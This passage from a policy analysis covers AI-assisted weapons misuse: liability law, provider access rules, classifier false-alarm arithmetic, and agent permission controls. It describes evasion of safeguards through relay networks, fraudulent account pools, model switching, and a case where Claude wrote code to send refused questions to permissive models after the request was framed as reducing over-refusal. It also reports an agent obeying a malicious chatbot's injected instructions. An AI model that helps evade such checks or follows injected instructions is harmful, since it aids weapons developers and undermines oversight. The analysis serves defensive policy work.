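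Defenders of model rules can point out that the Code requires providers to think about agents. It names autonomy, tool use and control of physical systems as sources of risk. Testers must give the model tools and supporting software like those it will have in use, and must match the skills of the people likely to misuse it. A safeguard in the model also protects every agent built on it, while a rule for deployers would have to work at thousands of companies, many of which have no security specialist. A regulator with limited staff can also supervise 15 providers much more closely than 15,000 deployers.

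The documented weapons cases support the defenders of rules for models, because Anthropic supplied both the model and the account and could ban the user. The critics have a stronger case with the distributor's agent. Even if its model passed every test in the Code, a customer could still get a missile part machined because the distributor had connected a workshop and asked no questions. Rules for models seem adequate when one company provides both the model and the agent, as long as they cover the right weapons. When a deployer adds the dangerous tools, the law also needs to give the deployer a duty, such as reassessing the risk of misuse before connecting equipment that can make or ship restricted goods.

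### Negligence when a criminal stands in between

Somebody injured by a weapon could sue the company whose agent helped make it. In a negligence case, they generally have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused their injury. This is difficult to prove when the injury resulted from a third person's deliberate crime.

Two American cases about fertiliser bombs favour AI companies. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued makers of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser used in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because the bombers' own crime had broken the legal link between the sale and the deaths. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), another appeals court reached a similar result over the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. The court considered the few earlier fertiliser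 bombs too remote to have alerted the makers to the risk.

A case against Boeing supports the opposite conclusion. In the *September 11 Litigation* (2003), a federal judge let claims proceed that the company had designed its cockpit doors badly. Hijackers had deliberately crashed the planes, but keeping intruders out of the cockpit was one reason for having a secure door. The maker of a safeguard meant to stop a certain crime cannot easily argue that the crime was unforeseeable.

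An AI provider with a weapons classifier is closer to Boeing's position than to the fertiliser makers', because it has built a safeguard against this misuse and may have published reports on people who got past it. Those reports make foreseeability easier to prove, which unfortunately gives providers a reason to publish less. But a company is not negligent just because it foresaw a crime. The claimant still has to show what a reasonable provider would have done, and a safeguard that occasionally fails may still be reasonable.

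The provider's best defence could be to dispute causation by arguing that the weapons maker would have finished the same work with an open-weights model. A court would then need evidence of how much the provider's model helped. The large gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in some drone tests would help the claimant. A provider accused of assisting a novice with 2025 models could cite the laboratory trial, in which AI barely changed how many novices finished.

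A provider is more likely to be liable if it has been warned about misuse. American courts recognise a claim called negligent entrustment against people who give a dangerous item, such as a car, to someone they know or should know is likely to misuse it. Courts have mostly applied this to physical objects, but a claimant could argue by analogy that a provider should have closed an account after its staff identified a missile project.

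### Who pays when an agent is hijacked or an insider misuses it

Suppose a hijacker makes the distributor's agent send a customer's secret drawing to a rival. The customer has a contract with the distributor and can question whether the agent needed access to the drawing. The hijacker's crime is less of an obstacle to the customer's claim here, because the distributor was supposed to protect the drawing from outsiders. The distributor may want to recover its losses from the model's provider, but the provider's contract will often limit how much it has to pay.

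Under a California law, AB 316, the distributor could not defend itself by arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously. The law bars this defense for any company that developed, modified or used the AI system. These companies can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the injury.

An employer is usually liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, but not for everything they do with their work accounts. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an employee had leaked the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta, not his employer's business. If the distributor's warehouse clerk secretly collected addresses for an attack, the distributor could make the same argument. A victim could still bring a separate claim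 that the distributor itself was careless in giving the agent wider access than the clerk had.

### Product liability and the new EU directive

Product liability lets an injured person sue over a defective product, often without proving that its maker was careless. In the United States, it is still unclear whether courts will treat AI software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question. Providers may also claim immunity under Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. That defence looks weak when the company's own model generated the harmful material, but courts have not resolved this question either.

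The EU has settled more of these questions by statute. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states had to put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. An agent sold earlier generally stays under the old rules unless its maker changes it substantially, which may happen soon if the agent receives new models and tools.

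Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and relevant cybersecurity requirements. The model's provider can be liable as the maker of a component, and the company that built the agent can be liable as the maker of the whole product. A third party's contribution to the harm does not normally reduce a maker's liability to the victim. For example, if a hijacker exploited a security defect in a delivery robot's agent and injured a pedestrian, the company could not reduce the compensation by blaming the hijacker.

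Under the directive, a court can also order a company to disclose relevant documents, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Without such an order, a victim of an AI-assisted attack would have little chance of learning what the agent had done.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they did not use exclusively for work, and some lost data. According to the directive's explanatory text, information is not a product. A weapon design supplied by an agent may therefore fall outside the directive, and a victim would have to argue that the agent was defective because it supplied the design. The case would be much easier if someone were injured because the agent's controls had been hacked.

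National law still governs negligence claims. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make them easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A company selling agents across Europe therefore has to check negligence law in each country.

### Five situations under the different laws

The table compares the Yemen cell's missile software, the Moscow purchases and the chikungunya research with two invented cases at the distributor. In one, a hijacker makes the agent send a controlled drawing abroad. In the other, a warehouse clerk uses the agent to look for defence customers' delivery sites. The table assumes that the state and EU laws apply to the model's provider. It leaves out treaties because they bind countries.

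"Reached" means a law covers at least one party's conduct or requires a company to assess the risk in advance, even if nobody could prove a violation. "Disputed" means the answer depends on an unsettled legal question or on facts that are not public.

| Law | Missile software | Covert procurement | Dual-use biology | Hijacked agent | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Disputed: status of model output, provider's knowledge | Reached: shipment of controlled goods | Disputed: whether the information was public | Disputed: who exported the drawing | Not reached, unless data goes to a foreign person |
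| Criminal law | Disputed: possible link to a terrorist group | Reached: deliberate evasion of trade controls | Disputed: purpose and US jurisdiction | Reached: the hijacker, not the innocent company | Disputed: what the clerk intended |
| Sanctions | Disputed: who the users were | Reached: restricted supplies to Russia | Disputed: institute not named | Disputed: who received the drawing | Not reached, unless a sanctioned party is involved |
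| EU AI Act and Code | Disputed: conventional weapons not on the fixed list | Disputed: meaning of "weapon acquisition" | Reached: provider must assess CBRN risks | Disputed: whether the breach was serious | Not reached: the agent is probably not high-risk |
| California and New York AI laws | Not reached: conventional weapon, directed by people | Not reached | Reached: large developers must assess CBRN risks, but need not report this case | Not reached | Not reached |
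| Civil liability | Disputed: foreseeability, causation and an actual victim | Disputed: no known victim | Not reached: no known injury | Reached: the customer can sue over the drawing | Disputed: the employer's own carelessness, and any harm |

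## Deciding who gets access and screening what they do

A provider can refuse weapons work without waiting for a court to decide whether it is illegal. It writes rules for its customers, chooses who may open an account, and screens what they ask its models to do. It needs all three measures, because a rule won't stop a customer who lies, and confirming who a customer is tells the provider little about what they will ask for later.

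### What the rules forbid

Two of the largest providers rewrote their rules in autumn 2026. Anthropic's revised *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on November 20.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Developing weapons | Bans design, production, modification and testing; also names targeting and fire-control software and the arming of drones | Bans development of conventional weapons, CBRN weapons and explosives |
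| Buying weapons | Bans illegal purchases and sales, and evasion of licensing or export controls on weapons | Bans weapons procurement |
| Governments | May adapt the restrictions in contracts with certain government customers | Requires approval for national-security, intelligence and police uses; may grant exceptions to specific partners |
| Reselling access | Bans unauthorised resale and proxy services | Requires approval for services that give others direct access to its models |

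Anthropic's longer list is clearer about software. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that the new version explicitly covers guidance and control software, which is what the Yemen cell was writing. OpenAI's one-line ban is broader on purchasing. Read literally, it would stop a police force from using an agent to compare pistol prices unless OpenAI approved.

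Anthropic's narrower wording on purchases does not cover the Moscow case well. A magnetic sensor or a solar wafer is not a weapon, and the policy's general ban on illegal activity refers to the laws of the user's own jurisdiction. For a buyer in Moscow, those laws do not include European trade controls. Anthropic could still ban him because it does not serve Russia. A middleman in a country it does serve might argue that the policy allows what he is doing, although the policy also bans fraud. Anthropic could close this gap by forbidding customers to use its models to hide the real buyer or destination of export-controlled goods.

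Both policies allow or forbid most engineering work according to its purpose. Building an autopilot for a survey drone, for example, breaks neither policy. Anthropic also does not exclude whole industries, so a missile manufacturer may use Claude for payroll.

The exceptions for governments can allow some weapons work. Anthropic can adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI limits each exception to the approved partner, use and conditions, and requires human judgment in decisions about the use of force. A contractor that only claims to work for a defence ministry gets no exception from either company. But anyone checking an agent used by the ministry should ask for the contract, because the published policy may not apply.

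The rules also apply to a deployer's customers. The law firm Marks & Clerk, in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), warns that a company running a chatbot on Claude may be at risk from its users' behaviour and should check whether its terms of use cover this. If the distributor's agent runs on Claude, the distributor therefore needs a weapons clause for its own customers. Anthropic also requires a qualified person who can monitor and stop potentially dangerous equipment. This might prevent an accident in the distributor's workshop, but it may not prevent the workshop from making missile parts, which can be made without an accident.

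OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to automated and manual monitoring. Its new approval rule for access services restores some advance checking, but it does not cover a company just because its product runs on an OpenAI model. So the distributor could launch its purchasing agent without asking OpenAI first.

### Who can open an account

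Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, among other countries. Business Today reports that it now also excludes certain organisations owned or controlled by people or companies in those places. A Chinese weapons maker could therefore not sign up through a subsidiary in Singapore without hiding who owns it. Regional limits are simple to apply, but they are a crude guide to purpose because they shut out a crop scientist in Wuhan and let in a weapons developer in any approved country. They are also easy to evade. The Russian drone team got around them by sending its traffic through rented servers.

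Techzine reported in *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* that, to verify a user's identity, Anthropic might store a scan of their government identity document, a photo or video, and measurements of their face. Business customers were exempt, including those who connect their software directly to Claude. This exemption limits the check's usefulness against weapons work, because many commercial agents connect this way. A provider can check the contracts a business signs and the invoices it pays, but a contract with a software company does not identify the people who use its product.

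Anthropic now asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail the check. Most honest users therefore avoid the check, but a weapons developer who uses an ordinary payment card and address may avoid it too.

Under a trusted access programme, users must apply before they can use a sensitive capability. Anthropic has such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, in which approved users work with adjusted safeguards. It has also set one up with the US government for the advanced biology capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1. It told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might qualify for exemptions.

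The usage policy lists no similar programme for drone or aerospace engineers, so an engineer at a survey company may have nowhere to apply if their requests keep triggering a weapons classifier. If providers block more drone and aerospace work, they should give civilian engineers a way to prove what they do.

### How relays, stolen keys and false names get round the checks

Fake accounts are available in bulk, and several Chinese AI companies have used them to distil Claude into their own models. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and internet connections that appeared to come from private homes. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

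The customers in these cases were AI companies, but a weapons developer can buy access through the same kind of network. After its ban, the life-sciences platform behind the chikungunya application was soon using subscriptions under new names, and its users still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention.

Sometimes the user does not know which company's model is answering. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, had sent some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. Over ten days, it passed on almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One user, whom Anthropic thinks probably belonged to the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a person under surveillance. Anthropic could not have checked that user's identity, because the user had never tried to open an account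 with it.

A stolen key is harder to spot than a fake account, because it belongs to a real customer who has already passed any identity check. The provider has to notice a change in how the key is used, such as a small accounting firm's account starting to send requests around the clock from another continent.

Banning fake accounts one at a time achieves little when their operators have many more ready. Anthropic tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them and remove them together. It has also worked with partners to take down relay networks. These measures make evasion slower and more expensive but do not end it.

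Trusted access programmes should be harder to cheat because they have far fewer members and the provider can telephone the applicant's laboratory. A relay would need help from someone at an approved institution. Such help is possible, and an employee who misuses genuine access would pass every check, so the institution has to control what its staff can do.

### How a classifier works

Developers train a classifier on examples that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless. The classifier then scores each new request, and the provider acts on those that score above a chosen threshold. It can block the exchange, send it to a weaker model, or pass it to a person for review. A lower threshold catches more weapons work but also more harmless requests, such as homework questions.

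Anthropic's biological classifiers check users' messages and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous information. Checking the answers matters because an innocent-looking question can lead to a dangerous reply. In 2025, Anthropic applied this protection only to models it thought might give real help to weapons makers, while a separate team watched for misuse across all its models.

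Nuclear weapons pose an additional problem for a private company because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic therefore developed its nuclear classifier with government laboratories and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. The classifier separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as questions about power reactors. In preliminary tests it was right 96% of the time. Anthropic has since used it on real Claude traffic, where early results suggest it performs well.

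An accuracy figure of 96% is hard to interpret without knowing which mistakes make up the other 4%. If ten of 100,000 conversations about nuclear technology are worrying, a classifier that wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones produces about 4,000 false alarms. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the same conversations while missing all ten worrying ones. Buyers comparing classifiers should ask for the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases flagged, instead of overall accuracy.

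In 2026, after finding the conventional-weapons cases, Anthropic added classifiers that detect and block work on high-yield explosives and weapons development. It expects them to be imperfect because the engineering has many civilian uses, but it would rather have a tool it can improve than no tool. That is reasonable as long as people don't treat having a classifier as proof that it works.

Requests about flight software are probably harder to classify than requests about nuclear physics, because thousands of engineers ask how to keep a small aircraft on course, while few civilians ask how to build a warhead. Procurement requests may be harder still, because a request for three quotes on magnetic sensors contains little that even a perfect detector could identify as weapons development.

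### Ten harmful sessions among ten million

Weapons work is rare, so even a very good classifier mostly raises false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions in a month and 10 of them are part of weapons projects. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alerts: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in a thousand is genuine. A reviewer who spends twenty minutes on each alert would need more than 3,300 hours to check them all. To make half of the alerts genuine, the provider would have to cut its false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

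It can instead add a second, slower and more careful check. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share of total that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in a million |
| After the first stage | About 10 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| After the second stage | About 9 | About 100 | About 1 in 13 |

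The reviewers now have about 109 alerts, which take them 36 hours, but the two stages together catch 85.5% of harmful sessions (0.95 × 0.90) rather than 95%.

The second stage achieves this only if it has new information, such as the account's history or the other files in the project. A second model that reads the same few lines would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. It is also optimistic to assume that the classifier catches 95% of harmful sessions, however well the users disguise them. If good disguises cut that figure to 20%, the first stage would catch two of the ten harmful sessions and still produce 10,000 false alarms.

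Even after both stages, 12 out of 13 flagged sessions are innocent. A provider can still block a single answer automatically, because doing so does little harm to an innocent user. It shouldn't close accounts or call the police on the same evidence. Similarly, under Anthropic's policy, a blocked answer does not by itself count as a violation.

### Why it helps to link sessions and accounts

Most documented weapons developers split their work across sessions, so the provider needs to look at more than one. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of the sessions in a disguised weapons project and 1% of innocent sessions. A single flag is weak evidence, because a weapons session is only twenty times as likely to be flagged as an innocent one.

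Now suppose the provider looks at ten sessions from one account and investigates if at least three are flagged. With p as the chance of a flag in each session, the chance of an investigation is:

1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9 − 45p²(1 − p)^8

The rule would catch about 32% of such weapons projects and flag about 0.011% of innocent accounts, or one in 8,800. With the same weak classifier, a weapons project is now about 2,800 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent account, instead of 20 times. Over thirty sessions, the rule would catch about 96% of such projects but also flag one innocent account in 300, so the provider would have to require more flags as the number of sessions grows.

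The weak point in this calculation is that it assumes innocent users are flagged at random, when the same ones will be flagged repeatedly. A company that makes survey drones asks about flight control every day and could reach three flags within days. Linking sessions therefore works best when the provider also uses the combined history to clear people. That history may show farm maps, a civilian customer and aircraft that always return to base.

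The provider also has to link accounts. Anthropic connected the relay behind the orthopoxvirus application to a group of accounts it had already banned, because both used the same internet proxies. Shared payment cards and reused project files can also link accounts. A shared internet connection doesn't prove that accounts have a shared purpose, since many students at one university may use the same connection.

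In one fraud case that Anthropic identified, a Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed how the company deceived and charged its customers. Anthropic could recognise the fraud only by looking at the operation as a whole.

For an agent like the distributor's, the provider may receive every customer's requests through one account, so it cannot tell whether ten questions about motors came from ten farmers or one weapons maker. The distributor could attach a stable code to each customer's requests without giving the provider names. The distributor should also link orders itself, because it knows the delivery addresses and the provider does not.

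### When the text does not reveal the purpose

Anthropic uses the venom and toxin research to argue that screening alone cannot protect advanced biology. A method for redesigning a toxin may lead to a painkiller or a poison, and a scientist would ask for much the same help with either. Users who openly state a plan to hurt people are probably not very sophisticated, since Anthropic says sophisticated users know providers are looking for them and keep an innocent explanation ready.

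A classifier strict enough to stop weapons makers would also block useful medical work. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. It would still filter the most dangerous material, judge everything else partly by the user's account and institution, and store enough data to investigate misuse.

The first half of this argument is convincing. If two people can honestly send the same request for opposite reasons, no amount of training will let a classifier tell them apart from the text. The second half is weaker because a person's identity doesn't reveal their intent either. For example, an identity check would have cleared the scientists at the Soviet Union's Biopreparat.

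A check can make somebody answerable. A named scientist at a known university has colleagues, a safety committee and a career to lose, and the provider knows whom to call if the work changes direction. The same can be true at a military institute, so the provider has to decide which institutions it trusts. That is partly a political judgment, and Anthropic should say so when it chooses members with the US government.

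### What honest users pay for this

Researchers have already had trouble with strict classifiers. Claude Fable 5 launched with biology safeguards that switched users to a weaker model, sometimes when they asked about laboratory results or symptoms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's own tests. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity.

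Part of the improvement in cybersecurity came from a rule change. Anthropic began to let Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, though not write programs that exploit them, so some requests it used to block became acceptable. The change may well be sensible, but it doesn't mean the classifier got better at telling good requests from bad ones. A provider that announces fewer false alarms should also report whether it now misses more harmful requests.

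Trusted access is easier to get for people backed by an institution. A professor at a large American university can get a letter from the dean and probably has an office to fill in the forms. An independent scientist, a start-up with three employees or a hospital in a poor country will find it harder. A researcher in an unsupported country cannot apply honestly, however harmless the work. Providers can reduce this unfairness by publishing their criteria, answering applications by a fixed date and letting people appeal, but some will remain as long as they use nationality or location as a sign of risk.

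Identity checks create a privacy problem. A person cannot replace a leaked face scan as they would a stolen password. Dissidents and journalists may also have good reasons not to give their names to a company that governments can order to hand over records. Checking only suspicious accounts limits how much data a provider collects, and deleting the scan after a successful check would limit how much it keeps.

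Zero data retention is the hardest of these conflicts. Law firms, hospitals and defence contractors may have promised clients that no outside company will keep their information. A classifier can still block a dangerous request under a zero-retention contract, because it needs the text only while the model is working. But once the text is deleted, the provider cannot compare this week's session with last month's or investigate a warning that arrives later, which makes weapons work split across sessions much harder to detect.

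Anthropic says that safe access to advanced biology requires stored data. Yet it has also offered eligible customers Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until a new storage system is ready. That system will keep the data in cloud infrastructure that only the customer controls. If someone hijacked an honest company's agent, the company would have a record to examine. The system would help much less against a dishonest customer, who could refuse to hand over the records or, if the system allowed it, delete them.

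As a reasonable compromise, the provider could delete the conversations but keep a record of each alert, with the date, the account, the type of warning and perhaps a short summary. It could then count repeated warnings, although a reviewer could not check whether the classifier had been right. For the most sensitive capabilities, such as designing changes to viruses, providers should refuse to combine full access with zero data retention. A hospital that only wants help with appointment letters does not need those capabilities.

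### When the user goes to another model

A user refused by one model can try another. The life-sciences platform used more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse, and its developer had an automatic test that failed if one of these questions reached Claude. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer described the work as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

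A user blocked by one model may switch to another from the same provider. Employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says they chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The bird flu researcher also ended up with older Claude models, but Anthropic counts that as a success because those models could do much less. Providers should therefore base each model's safeguards on what that model can do, and extend them to older models that are still good enough for weapons work.

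Users of an open-weights model have no provider that can ban them or read their requests. Rescorla concludes that providers cannot in practice prevent misuse by sophisticated users, and that governments should concentrate on the effects of misuse. He says the best Chinese models, which include the best open-weights models, have historically been about six months to a year behind the leading American ones, though GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 are competitive on some tasks.

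Anthropic's tests also suggest that the lag depends on the task. When the models estimated where Twitter users lived, Kimi K3's median error of 26 km fell between those of Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, so a refusal from Claude would hardly inconvenience someone who wanted that kind of help. Kimi K3 also dropped a simulated payload within 5 m of a stationary target on 83% of flights, close to Mythos Preview's 92%. The gap was much wider for hitting moving cars and for flying with unreliable GPS. Anthropic warns against mistaking the gap for safety.

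Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, could shorten the lag. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's distillation campaign between May and July 2026. In Anthropic's research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous abilities even when few of the answers concerned dangerous subjects, and the original model's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise these risks, since distillation also creates cheaper competitors.

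Whether a delay is justified depends on the weapon and on how people use the time. Restricting access to the best AI help with engineering viruses for a year could give governments time to improve vaccines and the screening of DNA orders. Since an outbreak could kill people far from where it started, even a small reduction in the risk may justify some inconvenience to biologists. For conventional weapons, a year's delay may protect people in a war that is already under way, but it helps air-defence engineers only if someone funds their work during that year.

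Besides delaying weapons developers, a provider can learn what they are building while they still prefer a monitored model. Anthropic would have known nothing about the Yemen cell's failed launch if the cell had worked offline from the start. This is a reason to watch some accounts briefly before closing them, although a provider that helps a missile project in order to study it would take a serious legal and moral risk.

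Strict screening is much harder to justify when a free model already does the job nearly as well. False alarms burden honest users just as much, but a weapons developer can switch to the free model in an afternoon. Providers should compare their models with the best open-weights ones at every major release and concentrate their strictest controls on tasks where their own models are clearly better or where a single success could be catastrophic. They should still close the account of anyone they know to be building weapons, even if the help is available elsewhere.

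Substitution is less of a problem for the distributor, because a customer it turns away can download another model that evening but won't get access to the distributor's suppliers, warehouse or machine tools.

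## Limiting what employees and agents can do inside a company

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new medicines. The company's scientists changed its own molecule-generating model to seek out toxic compounds instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, the model produced about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules.

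The exercise was deliberate, and nobody made any of the molecules. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that the company was preparing a conference talk on the dual-use risks of its field. It gave the talk in Switzerland and later briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable because the world already has enough chemical weapons. That is a fair objection to claims about uplift, but it doesn't change what the experiment showed about access.

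Two of the paper's four authors worked for the company, including its chief executive, Sean Ekins, so nobody involved had to break into anything. These scientists acted openly and published what they had done, so the experiment is not evidence that employees often misuse such models. But an employee with worse intentions could have had the same access and kept the result secret.

Hendrix reports in *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons* that researchers proposed better ethics training and an industry code of conduct under which companies would train employees and secure their technology. Training helps honest staff recognise a problem, but a company also needs limits that work even if the person using the system has bad intentions.

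### Giving each agent its own identity and little access

The distributor with the purchasing agent should start by giving each agent its own login. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends a unique identity that other software can verify cryptographically. A person or department should be responsible for each agent, and a central register should list every agent. The distributor should also record whether an agent was acting alone or for a particular user, so that it can find out which buyer had the agent open a drawing.

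Most of the work is administrative. But IMDA acknowledges that current login systems do not work well when an agent serves several people with different permissions or starts other agents.

IMDA also advises that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. This would stop the distributor's warehouse clerk from using the agent to read aircraft drawings that he cannot open himself. The consultancy Knovel tested such a limit for City Developments, a Singapore property company. Its testers logged in to seven accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about parts of the business that those accounts were not authorised to view. They compared the answers with those that authorised users received. The distributor could run the same test with the clerk's account and a fake drawing.

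An agent should also have only the tools and data its task requires. IMDA prefers limits built into the software to instructions in a prompt. The distributor's agent may change a delivery address even if it has been told never to do so, but it can't if its account has no permission to change addresses.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, tightly limits what its payroll agent can see and do. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, because a separate secure system does the calculations and gives it only reference numbers. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total payment, and the secure system blocks anything outside the agent's authority. The distributor's agent could similarly order a part by its reference number without opening the drawing.

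Tight limits make an agent less useful. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible so they can warn engineers if a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing event. Sharing that widely may be sensible for marketing plans, but it is a poor choice for controlled aircraft drawings.

### Approving actions instead of sessions

A buyer who authorises an agent to place orders all day is approving orders that do not exist yet. Approval for a sensitive action should name the item, quantity, recipient and address, and lapse if any of these changes. This prevents someone from getting approval for a harmless order and then redirecting it.

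IMDA is less strict: it accepts permissions that last for a session, but asks for human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, mixes the two approaches. It reads files without asking, and permission to edit them lasts for one session. Permission to run a command can be permanent, but the agent may ask again if a similar command looks suspicious.

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions interrupts work. Suppose the distributor's agent takes 400 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 20 hours. If only 5% are sensitive, checking those takes one hour, so careful approval is practical only if the company keeps the list of actions that need it short.

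A second person should approve the most sensitive actions, because approval by the user protects the company from the agent's mistakes but not from misuse by the user. The distributor should require a second approval for purchases of parts on a named list, exports of controlled goods or drawings, and any change in an agent's purpose. Such changes would include reversing the goal of a drug-discovery model or connecting a purchasing agent to a workshop.

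The second person must understand the goods and must not report to the person asking. If no such person is available, the order should wait. IMDA likewise recommends refusing an action by default when the approver can't be reached. A small company may have only one employee who knows which sensors are export-controlled, so it may have to pay an outside adviser and accept some delay.

A company can also bar an agent from certain actions. Dayos, which sells AI automation, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, whether staff could undo a mistake, and whether a person could realistically check the work. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. The agent is barred from the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings and permissions. This restriction is especially useful against insiders, who might otherwise have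 the agent widen its own access.

### Keeping records and ending access

The company needs logs that the people who appear in them cannot rewrite. One method is to store each entry with a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so someone outside the department should regularly receive a copy of the latest one.

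Each log entry should record who made the request, what the agent did, who approved it and which documents the agent had read. The log should also include blocked attempts. The model's own account of its behaviour is less reliable because, as IMDA warns, its stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. These logs make a diversion harder to hide and help the company reconstruct a hijacking. They also cost money to store and can accumulate secrets, so the distributor should log a drawing's reference number instead of a copy.

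When an employee changes jobs or leaves, the company should review both their login and everything they could do through its agents. For example, a buyer may have created an agent, given it an access key and scheduled it to run every night. If the company closes only the buyer's email account, the agent keeps running. IMDA's examples of events that should prompt a review include new models, tools and regulations but not staff changes, which companies should add. The review takes managers and IT staff some time and may interrupt work that colleagues did not know depended on the employee.

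### Why the same limits contain a hijacked agent

These limits also work against outsiders because of how agents use tools. As Rescorla explains, the model sends a request to the software around it, which runs the tool and returns the result without notifying the user. That software can refuse any request outside the agent's permissions. An instruction hidden in a supplier's email may therefore alter the model's requests without changing what the agent's account can do.

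The evidence from 2026 supports relying on such limits more than on the model's ability to recognise an attack. Rescorla concluded in July that nobody yet knows how to secure agents completely. Zhang and colleagues found that defences designed for systems that only produce answers do not fully carry over to agents with outside data and tools. Google and Singapore government agencies tested how an agent that operates a computer responded to a malicious chatbot. In some cases, the agent followed the chatbot's instructions and opened arbitrary web addresses. IMDA's account gives no success rate, so companies cannot use it to estimate how often this would happen. One remedy it suggests is a list of approved websites, which would work even if the model were fooled.

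There is therefore still no reliable way to prevent prompt injection, but a company can reliably block specific consequences of it. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which IMDA lists as further reading, recommends that an unsupervised agent have no more than two of these abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching sensitive data or systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. The distributor's agent has all three, since it reads suppliers' emails, opens customers' drawings and sends orders.

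The distributor could split the work between two agents. The first would read suppliers' emails but have no access to drawings or orders. It would pass on only a part number, a price and a delivery date, each in a fixed field, and the second agent would use those fields to prepare the order. The fixed fields would keep a hidden instruction to send out a drawing from reaching the second agent, but they would not stop a false price.

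A hijacked agent can still misuse every permission it has. It may also give the person approving an order a misleading summary, so the approval screen should show the recipient and address directly from the order system.

### How the controls fail

A service account is a login for software instead of a person. Companies often let several programs and employees share one because it saves work. If the distributor's agents and four of its buyers all log in as "purchasing", nobody can tell from the log which of them placed an order. The account also has every permission that any of them needs. When a buyer leaves, nobody wants to cancel the account because the others would be locked out.

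Someone who has approved hundreds of correct orders will probably check the next one less carefully. IMDA suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change a request and how quickly they respond. These figures are hard to interpret, because a low rejection rate may also mean that the agent works well and the staff are honest. The distributor would learn more by occasionally inserting a fake order that should be rejected. If an approver accepts eight out of ten such orders, the control isn't working.

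Asking for approval less often can also help. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, found that it needed to reduce the burden on people approving its coding agents' actions, so it let the agents run some commands without approval inside isolated environments. This suits software, where mistakes can stay inside the test environment, but the distributor cannot contain the effects of shipping a valve in the same way.

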